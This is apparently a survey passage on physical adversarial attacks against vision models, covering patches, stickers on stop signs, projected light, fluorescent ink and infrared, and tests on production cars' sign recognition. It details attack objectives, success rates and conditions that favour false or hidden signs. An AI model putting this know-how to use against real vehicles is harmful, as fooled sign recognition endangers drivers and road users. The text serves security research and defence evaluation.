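$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The function A transforms the patch p, for instance by rotating or resizing it, and pastes it into the image x at the location l. The average covers images, locations and transformations, so the patch cannot depend on a particular background or position. The objective does not penalize visible changes.

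Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give a single label to a photo that may contain several objects, so it learns to label the most prominent one. An optimised patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. They therefore expected that a detector, which can label many objects at once, would report the patch as an extra object and still find the rest.

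"Adversarial Patch" tested patches with the target label "toaster" on five ImageNet networks, pasting each patch at random places into 400 random images for every patch size. Some patches were tested on the same networks used to make them, while the transfer attack used a patch optimised on four networks and tested on the fifth. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, produced the "toaster" label much less often than the adversarial patches, so the effect does not come simply from adding a toaster to the scene.

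There is much less physical evidence. In their best-known demonstration, VGG16, one of the networks they had optimised the patch for, classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also had some success against a phone app whose model they did not have, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. They gave no success rate for printed patches.

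Later results on transfer are mixed. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested patches on models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch made for one model lowered that model's score from 0.90 to 0.79 and left the others practically unaffected. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches transferred from convolutional detectors to transformer classifiers, but it did not compare them with random or harmless patches, so some of the errors may have come from the patches covering part of the image.

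### How far a printed patch reaches

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a physical attack succeeds from different camera positions, a question Lu and colleagues had raised nine years earlier. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photos of each from different positions. Their white-box, targeted attack on a transformer classifier succeeded in 45.3% of the photos overall, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

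| Distance | Less than 15° off-centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The 66.9% is odd, since the patches failed almost completely at the same angles from closer up. With only seven objects, different ones may dominate different cells of the table, so the drop beyond three metres is more reliable than the individual figures. Patches also have less effect on object detectors as distance increases. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 metres away from a printed patch.

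Yuan and Zhang also tested the usual shortcut of pasting a transformed patch into an image. For close, steep views, this method gave a success rate of about 60%, compared with 0.2% for the printed patch. A pasted patch can stay clear and complete at angles where a real one would look squashed or partly disappear. Success rates from pasted patches, including those of Brown and colleagues, are therefore poor guides to how well a printed patch would work when photographed from the side.

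Yuan and Zhang used computer reconstructions of real scenes to compare patches made with and without EOT. Without EOT, a patch had almost no effect away from the view it was optimised for, as Lu and colleagues had found in 2017. EOT considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked, mainly by simulating changes in geometry. Simulating larger changes helped little more, and even the best patches failed from far away or at steep angles.

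## Stickers, ink and light on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a sign classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in most of their photos and video frames. They called their method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Lu and colleagues later tested the altered stop signs on two detectors, and researchers still test new attacks on the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built. Later groups replaced the stickers with projected light, shadows, fluorescent ink and infrared light, mainly to make the attack harder to notice.

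### The RP2 objective

Somebody who alters a road sign cannot also alter the trees behind it, as the whole-image perturbations of 2016 would require, and the background changes as the car moves. The perturbation also has to work from many viewpoints and use colours that a printer can produce. RP2 combines these requirements in one objective:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

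The last term is expectation over transformation. Here x_i is one view of the sign, δ is the perturbation, f_θ is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that label. T_i applies the geometry of that view to the perturbation, so that it turns and shrinks with the sign. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all their views. Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation might miss some physical effects, so they photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They then added synthetic variation by randomly cropping the photos, changing their brightness and distorting their geometry.

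The photographs show the unaltered sign, and a program pastes the perturbation onto them. They capture how a sign's appearance varies, but not how printed stickers look through a camera.

M_x is the mask, a grid the size of the classifier's input, with a 1 wherever the attack may change the image and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation by the mask deletes every change outside the permitted area, so the mask keeps the perturbation on the sign and determines its shape. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some masks like graffiti, reasoning that people expect vandalism on road signs and ignore it.

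The first term penalises the size of the perturbation, and a larger λ gives a fainter one. The remaining term, NPS, is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had introduced for their eyeglass frames:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

P is the set of colours that the printer can produce, and R(δ) is the set of colours in the perturbation. For each colour in R(δ), the formula multiplies together its distances from all the colours in P. Suppose a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a pale grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white would score 1 × 0 = 0. Because the distances are multiplied, a colour needs to be close to only one printable colour to get a low score. The penalty steers the attack away from colours that the printer would reproduce inaccurately,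 but it doesn't address blur or glare.

### Fifteen positions and a drive

No standard test for physical attacks existed in 2017, so Eykholt and colleagues proposed one with two stages. In the first stage, they photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. This rule excludes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. Kurakin and colleagues' figure of two thirds had included such mistakes.

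For the second stage, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it on a straight track. They started about 250 feet (76 metres) away and drove at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame because they assumed a real car would process only some frames and take a majority vote. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

The researchers ran these tests on two classifiers they trained themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognised 17 kinds of American sign and was right on 91% of its test images. GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, but the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to photograph. Its test accuracy was 95.7%.

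| Classifier | Altered sign | Target label | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop, full printed poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stop, graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Stop, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Right Turn, printed poster | Stop | 73.33% | not reported |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stop, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

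LISA-CNN labelled the clean stop sign correctly in every frame of the baseline drive, so the perturbations clearly caused the errors. The exact driving percentages deserve less weight. A car at 20 mph covers 250 feet in about 8.5 seconds. If the phone recorded 30 frames per second and every tenth frame was classified, that run would give only about 25 classified frames, and neighbouring frames look similar.

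The stationary percentages are based on one result per position, so 66.67% means 10 of 15 positions. Grouping the positions by distance shows where the attacks failed.

| Altered sign and classifier | 5 feet, 0° to 60° | 10 feet, 0° to 30° | 15 and 20 feet, 0° and 15° | 25 to 40 feet, 0° only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti stickers, LISA-CNN | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Abstract stickers, LISA-CNN | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
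| Abstract stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Right Turn poster, LISA-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

The stop-sign attacks failed only at close range, never from 25 feet or more, whereas Lu and colleagues' printed signs had mostly shown the opposite pattern. Part of the reason is probably that the photos were cropped tightly and resized, as Lu and colleagues had pointed out, so a sign 40 feet away looks as large as one 5 feet away. The effects of distance and angle are also hard to separate, because every photo from beyond 20 feet shows the sign straight on and only the 5-foot photos include angles above 30 degrees. But angle cannot explain all the failures, because the graffiti stickers failed at 5 feet even when the camera faced the sign directly.

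A car at 20 mph needs roughly 40 feet to stop, so if the attack fails only at 5 feet, the classifier recognises the stop sign too late for the car to stop.

The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN from every position, but sometimes with low confidence. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. In one successful attack on the Right Turn sign, the top class had a probability of 0.13. A system that rejected uncertain answers would have discarded some of these misclassifications, just as Sharif and colleagues' confidence threshold rejected several impersonations.

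GTSRB-CNN's predictions were more confident, whether or not the attack succeeded. From straight ahead, it gave the target label a probability of at least 0.88 at all seven distances. At 15 degrees off-centre, it gave "Stop" a probability of 0.90 from 15 feet and "Speed Limit 80" a probability of 0.97 from 20 feet. One result per position is not enough to tell whether such a reversal comes from the viewpoint or from a small difference in light or cropping.

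### How far the sticker results carry over

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the clean images they had given RP2, which a car could not rely on. When they instead used pseudo-random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the target label less often. The rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. However, LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN did so 100% of the time.

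They also had white-box access to both classifiers. They argued that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering it, and that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker in any case. They left open whether RP2 would work against a model whose internals the attacker did not know.

Their test on household objects used Inception v3, a network trained by others, again with white-box access. The network classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a "phone" in 9 of 10 positions between 2 and 20 feet away, and a coffee mug with a sticker as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 positions between 8 and 32 inches away. The four failures with the mug were all at 24 inches or more, and each time the network called it a pitcher, which is wrong but fairly close. The method therefore works on a larger, general-purpose network, but it failed on the mug at a distance where it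 had worked on road signs.

The choice of road-sign classifier matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained each network design on both American and German signs to separate the effect of the design from that of the data. They included a third specialist network, CNN-STN, with a spatial transformer module that learns to straighten and zoom in on the sign before the network classifies it. They printed stop signs with either an inconspicuous or an openly visible perturbation, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them.

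| Network design | American signs, inconspicuous | American signs, visible | German signs, inconspicuous | German signs, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Each figure is the share of results with the attacker's target label.*

LISA-CNN trained on American signs, the combination used for most of the original sticker results, was the easiest target. The same design trained on German signs almost never gave the target label under the inconspicuous attack. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the difference to the German dataset's greater size and variety, with about 52,000 images in 43 classes compared with about 7,000 in 16 for the American one. They also attacked five general-purpose networks digitally and found them mostly less vulnerable than the specialist ones.

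Unlike the original RP2, this attack used only synthetic views and no photographs of real signs, so it may have been weaker. With a target rate of 0%, the network may still have given the sign another wrong label. Even so, a 100% success rate on LISA-CNN is poor evidence about sign classifiers in general, and many later papers report results on this network.

### Projected light and shadows

Unlike a sticker, which stays visible on the sign, projected light leaves no trace once someone turns it off. It adds to the light the sign already reflects, so it can brighten parts of the sign but not darken them, and its effect weakens as the surroundings get brighter. In 2021, Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector in an attack called SLAP. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues later compared their near-infrared attack with SLAP in simulation,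 using 100 images of stop signs at a light level of 120 lux, about as dim as a corridor. Their attack succeeded on all 100 images, which they describe as on a par with SLAP. They consider visible projection far from stealthy because people can see the pattern too.

Shadows instead darken part of the sign and add a sharp edge that the classifier may treat as part of the design. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included a 2022 shadow attack in a digital comparison on a ResNet-18 classifier. The shadow attack succeeded about as often as PGD and the paper's own method, but changed pixels three times as much on average as the paper's method did.

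Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions on both specialist and general-purpose networks in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*. All three attacks had high success rates. Networks with spatial transformers resisted best, particularly when the attack changed only the lighting. This agrees with most of the results for CNN-STN, but that network failed 100% of the time under the visible attack on German signs, so a spatial transformer is not a dependable defence. Khan and colleagues also made all their changes digitally, so they did not test whether a camera would pick up a faint shadow in changing light.

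### Fluorescent ink

Fluorescent ink is transparent in ordinary light, but it absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it as visible colour. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this ink to make a perturbation that an attacker can switch on at a chosen moment. The work appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference as *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025), which reported the same headline success rate of 98.31% in low light.

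The team filmed signs on a closed road with a production car's dashcam, but used research models on a separate computer to recognise them. The attack needed only the models' outputs, not their gradients. It could aim to make a classifier misread a sign, hide a sign from a detector, or make a detector report a stop sign where there was only a blank sign.

| Light on the sign | Misread (four classifiers) | Hidden (two detectors) | False stop sign (two detectors) |
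|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.9% to 100% | 87.8% to 91.6% | 98.3% to 98.7% |
| 1,000 lux | 92.2% to 94.3% | 64.9% to 69.2% | 88.3% to 95.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 74.6% to 84.1% | 25.9% to 31.5% | 83.4% to 89.6% |

Daylight makes the glow less visible and weakens the attack, especially when the goal is to hide a sign. Yuan and colleagues suggest that detectors respond readily to any outline on a blank sign, but that it is harder to stop them from detecting a real sign. Direct sunlight is well over ten times brighter than the brightest condition they tested, so the attack is mainly a threat at dusk, at night or in deep shade.

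Movement weakened the attack too. As the car went from standing still to 15 km/h, the rate of false stop signs fell from 91% to 77% on one detector, Faster R-CNN. The rate of misread signs fell from 100% to 83% on GoogLeNet but only from 99% to 93% on ResNet-50. Cars normally pass road signs much faster than 15 km/h.

The ink is invisible only until someone triggers it. The camera records the glow because it is visible light, so a person looking at the sign could see it too.

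Yuan and colleagues tested five defences, including image smoothing, random changes to the input and adversarial training, on eight classifiers. None reduced the attack's success rate by more than 2.44 percentage points, and it never fell below 96.72%. But adversarial training left seven of the eight classifiers with an accuracy below 40%, and defensive dropout left all of them below 60% on normal signs. Classifiers this inaccurate would be unusable in a car, so these results are weak evidence against well-applied versions of the defences. The team suggested checking each sign against a detailed map but did not test this.

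### Infrared light

Camera sensors without an infrared filter detect near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Infrared light on a sign can therefore change the image a classifier receives while the sign looks normal to a driver. Zimmer and colleagues projected an infrared pattern onto signs in an attack they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Earlier infrared attacks could usually cause only an arbitrary error, but this one could target a particular wrong label. Like the ink attack, it used the model's output probabilities and no gradients.

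They first simulated the effect at different light levels. Their hardest targeted task was to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Simulated light | Success on GTSRB-CNN | Success on LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 98.5% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 97.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 90.7% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 59.3% |
| 5,000 lux | 1.3% | 25.8% |

LISA-CNN again proved the easier target, and the attack collapsed on both networks between 3,000 and 5,000 lux.

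Zimmer and colleagues ran the physical tests at about 1,000 lux, well below that point. They made ten perturbations for each of five goals, which included lowering a speed limit, raising one and hiding a sign altogether. All of them worked indoors. Outdoors, the success rate was 80% for one goal, 90% for another and 100% for the other three. When they drove past the signs at 10 km/h, the intended error appeared in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the goal. At 30 km/h, it appeared in 84.4% to 98.0%. Speed made less difference than it had with the ink, although 30 km/h is still slow.

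Existing defences helped more than they did against ink. In simulation, smoothing the image reduced the attack's success rate from 95.2% to between 61.8% and 67.7%. Adversarial training reduced it to 62.9% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.7%.

Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack. It uses an image-segmentation model to count the separate shapes in a picture of a sign, since the projected pattern adds many shapes to a normally simple design. In photos taken from fixed positions, the detector missed about 2% of attacks and flagged no clean signs, but it missed 25.3% of attacks in frames from a moving car. They set a different threshold for each situation, apparently using the same images on which they measured performance, which would inflate the results. They tested the detector only on patterns they had already made, and an attacker who knew about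 it could look for patterns with fewer shapes.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues published a different infrared attack in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (June 2026). It uses fast-moving infrared lights, which a camera blurs into one solid shape if its exposure is long enough. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for this, so they tested the attack indoors and at night.

The researchers tested 12 models at distances from 5 to 20 metres. On a stop sign, ResNet-50 gave a wrong label in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. The researchers had used this model and one other to choose the light pattern's position. On the same images, the attack mostly failed against the other ten models close up and succeeded from far away. With the simpler of two patterns, none of the ten was wrong in more than 8.3% of frames at 5 metres, but eight were wrong in every frame at 20 metres. Glare probably covers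 a larger share of the sign when the sign is small in the picture. A car would then read the sign correctly only once it was close.

In one test, a car drove towards a speed limit sign in an indoor car park five times, at no more than 10 km/h. Across seven models, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. Larger versions of a design were not consistently safer, since ResNet-152 did worse than ResNet-50 in all five runs.

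The wrong labels suggest that this attack works rather crudely. The most common one was "No Vehicles", a German sign with a red ring around an empty white disc. A bright blob that washes out the middle of a sign would make it look much the same. A driver would still read the real sign correctly, but somebody who saw only the camera's image might not, so the wrong label may be reasonable given how little of the sign is visible in the image.

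An infrared filter stopped the attack. Kühr and colleagues photographed the same scene with and without one, using the same sensor. Two models misread every image taken without the filter and correctly read every image taken with it. A software check that looks for the colour fringe infrared light leaves around overexposed areas on that particular sensor was less reliable. It caught 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images.

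How much either infrared attack matters therefore depends on which cars have filters. Yuan and colleagues dismiss infrared attacks as easy to counter because most commercial cameras have a filter. Zimmer and colleagues say car makers often leave it out, because it costs money and makes cameras worse at seeing lane markings and other details in the dark. Both infrared teams tested their attacks on cameras without a filter, so their success rates apply to cars whose cameras also lack one.

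### Changes that look like part of the sign

Other recent work uses visible perturbations designed to look unremarkable. In September 2026, Automotive Testing Technology International described AdvWT, a method from Kyung Hee University and SeoulTech in South Korea that imitates wear and tear. A generative model learns what damaged signs look like, then the attack adjusts the simulated damage until a classifier misreads the sign. The researchers tested eight network designs on two collections of signs. The success rate was nearly perfect on small networks such as ResNet-18 and lower, but still substantial, on transformers. Printed speed limit signs with the simulated damage also misled a classifier indoors and outdoors, and from different distances and angles. In a separate study, 32 participants rated the simulated damage about as natural as real damage.

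AdvWT can also be used for defense. Classifiers trained on its artificially damaged signs got better at reading signs with real damage, which is useful even without attacks because weather eventually damages all signs. This does not establish that the same training would stop a new attack of this kind.

Ji and colleagues confined their perturbation to the edge of the sign and matched its colour and texture to the surroundings, leaving the number or symbol in the middle untouched. They attacked four classifiers trained on Chinese signs. In digital tests with full access to the model, the best success rates ranged from 80.1% to 92.0%. They then printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees. The success rate was 78.3% on the model they had made the perturbations for, and 43.3% to 51.7% when they tested the same prints on the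 other three. All four models classified the clean prints correctly, so the perturbation caused the errors.

The printed signs were small, so the test distances correspond to longer distances for full-size signs. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, and the American stop sign in Eykholt and colleagues' test measured 76, so a print at 1.5 metres looks about as large as that stop sign at 5.4 metres. That is still close for a moving car, and the attack's success was already falling with distance. Ji and colleagues also used image-similarity formulas to judge how noticeable their patches were, and left tests with people for later. They did not test any defences.

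Naturalistic patches hide the perturbation in a picture of something ordinary. The attack searches through the pictures that an image generator can produce instead of choosing each pixel freely, so the result should look fairly natural. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested such patches on a YOLOv5 detector, using the camera of a small research vehicle. They had trained the detector on German signs pasted into backgrounds from that camera. The patches lowered its confidence in the stop sign across the distances, patch sizes and positions tested. This is a weaker result than a success rate, because a detector still reports the sign unless its confidence falls below a set threshold. The researchers did not test any countermeasures, but they call for defences against changes confined to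 a small area.

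## What happens when attacks are tried on production cars

Car makers do not publish the models in their cars, so testers have to design the altered sign using a research model and hope that it also works on the car. They cannot see the car's camera images or confidence scores, and often the only visible output is a sign icon on the dashboard.

### One car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, reported what they believed was the first successful test of this kind. They altered speed limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit, then set them up among clean signs on a closed track in the Negev desert. They drove one car, which they did not name, around the track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. About 40%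 of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% figure applies to a heavily selected group of signs. The team screened about 1,500 designs on a second research classifier, and about 100 passed. The team then chose some of these by hand to print. An attacker could do the same, so the selection is realistic, but 40% is not the chance that any one design would work.

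Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a success if the car displayed the wrong limit or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. They counted a failure if the car displayed nothing. Somebody trying to hide a sign would count an empty display as a success, so the same laps would get a different score.

This test showed that a transfer attack on a production system is possible, but one vehicle is too few to establish how many other cars have the weakness or whether this car's system was unusually poor. Two later groups, in 2022 and 2024, also reported success against a single vehicle each, and they tried each attack only once.

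### Three published attacks on four recent cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four different 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 and do not say which is which.

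Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from recognising a real sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a 2018 version of RP2 aimed at detectors instead of classifiers, "Seeing isn't Believing" (SIB) from 2019, and "Fooling the Eyes" (FTE) from 2022. None of the three had public code, so they rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones on the research models used in the original papers, except for SIB, which did better.

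The team built each attack against two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gives five functions to attack. Three methods, two detectors and five functions make 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives. They drove on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign and travelling at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

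| Car and function | Clean sign recognised | Attack runs that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 18 |
| C2, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 6 of 18 |
| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 18 |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 18 |
| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 18 |

RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5 each worked against C2's stop-sign function in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the three original papers.

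Those earlier transfer rates did not predict the results on the cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but the version made on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. FTE failed in all 30 of its runs here, although it had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three results never differed. They could still calculate a confidence limit. For three failures in three runs, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 63%. The evidence from all the failing combinations together is much stronger. If each of the 28 had a true success rate of 10%, the chance of 84 failures in a row would be about 1 in 7,000.

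The team also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted all the sales of five brands, including one they did not test, as if every car from a brand had the same system as the one model they drove.

They reported their results to the makers of all four cars. Their agreement with the companies included keeping the models anonymous.

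### A sign the car has already stored

When Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed, they found that some cars keep displaying a sign after it is gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present, even after a minute, but C1 did not. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, whereas these three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position. The team call this spatial memorisation.

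It is sensible for a car to store the signs it detects, since a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign just before the car reaches it. This means that an attack meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while an appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that is not there, has to work only once.

Suppose a car has ten such moments as it approaches, and that the outcome at each is independent of the others. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout with probability

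$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The attack that makes a false sign appear succeeds on nearly twice as many approaches as the one that hides a real sign, even though the usual score, which averages success over video frames, would be 10% for appearing and 90% for hiding. To succeed on nine approaches out of ten, a hiding attack would need a success rate of about 99% at each moment, while an appearing attack would need only about 21%.

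Independence is a strong assumption, because the camera's view changes little from one moment to the next. If all ten outcomes on an approach were always the same, the attacks would succeed on 90% and 10% of approaches. The outcomes of real attacks are presumably somewhere between independent and identical.

Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on the four cars. None of the attacks worked on C1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled was C2, which had one. Wang and colleagues say only that memorisation may be a major factor. The scoring rule may have had a similar effect for C1, if an attack counted as failed once the car had displayed the stop sign, even briefly.

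The low speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car stores a sign after detecting it for one second, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time in each second, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The rooftop result could therefore understate the risk at normal speeds, though nobody has tested this on these cars.

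### Scoring the older attacks again

Few research groups can get hold of several cars, so Wang and colleagues proposed two formulas that estimate the effect of memory from tests on research models. SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA is for appearing attacks:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

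Here d is the distance from which the model can detect a clean sign. This distance is divided into n equal segments, and f is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack succeeds. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of vt in the time t it needs to store a sign, so the approach contains d/(vt) moments and each segment contains d/(nvt). In the worked example, d/(vt) is ten and the success rate is the same in every segment.

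So if hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rates in every segment, hiding is never easier. For example, with five segments and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

The formulas depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the car makers knows. The parked-car tests showed only that one second is enough. For a hiding attack with a 90% success rate over 30 metres at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% if t is one second and 0.9% if t is a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over that range of t and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, so their scores are better for comparing attacks than for predicting how a given car will behave.

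They reprinted the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors against research detectors at distances of up to 30 metres, and scored them both ways. The transfer columns average the results over six detectors that the attacks had not used.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frame average | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frame average | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
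| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Failing over one range of distances is enough to ruin an attack's SysHA score. White-box RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. FTE was weakest between 15 and 20 metres, at 3.1%. Both attacks even score higher when transferred to other models than with full access to the model. A likely reason is that SysHA falls so sharply when an attack works unevenly across distances that a few detectors on which it works at every distance can raise the average.

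These scores count an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before reaching it. For stop signs, this is too lenient to the car, which needs more than 20 metres to stop from 30 mph. White-box RP2 scores only 6.6% on SysHA, although it hid the sign over most of the distance in which a driver or a car could have responded to it. The tests on the four cars scored stop signs in the same way.

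The new scoring reverses some earlier judgements about appearing attacks. With white-box access, SIB's hiding form had a frame average about three times that of its appearing form, but when the scoring allows for memory, the appearing form scores 87.6% and the hiding form 45.1%. In transfer, the appearing form scores 64.2% and the hiding form 12.4%. The 2019 SIB paper also introduced a design intended to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances. When Wang and colleagues added it to RP2, the frame average rose from below 70% to above 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because a much cruder attack was already enough.

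A car's memory of the signs it has detected makes it easier to defend against hidden signs and harder to defend against false ones. A defence has to restore a hidden sign at only one moment, but it has to remove a false sign at every moment the sign appears.

### A 97% success rate for false signs

In November 2025, some of the same researchers reported a very different result on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a particular sign but most people do not. They tested these pictures on the sign-recognition systems of two cars from leading brands, which they kept anonymous for disclosure reasons.

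The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. The team drove past the picture ten times in each scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central screen. Because of the memory effect, they moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory had cleared. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. Ma and colleagues do not state the total number of runs, though one failure in 30 would round to 97%.

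| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide a real sign | Make a false sign appear |
| Attacks | Three older methods, rebuilt | One new method of their own |
| Vehicles | Four models | Two systems |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit, Children Crossing |
| Runs | 3 per combination, 90 in total | 10 per scenario, total not stated |
| Success rate | 6.67% | 97% |

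The two results are compatible because they measure success at opposite goals, and a memory that stores a sign after a single detection should make them differ in this way. Memory may not be the only reason, since Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap with fluorescent ink in brighter light on research detectors without such a memory.

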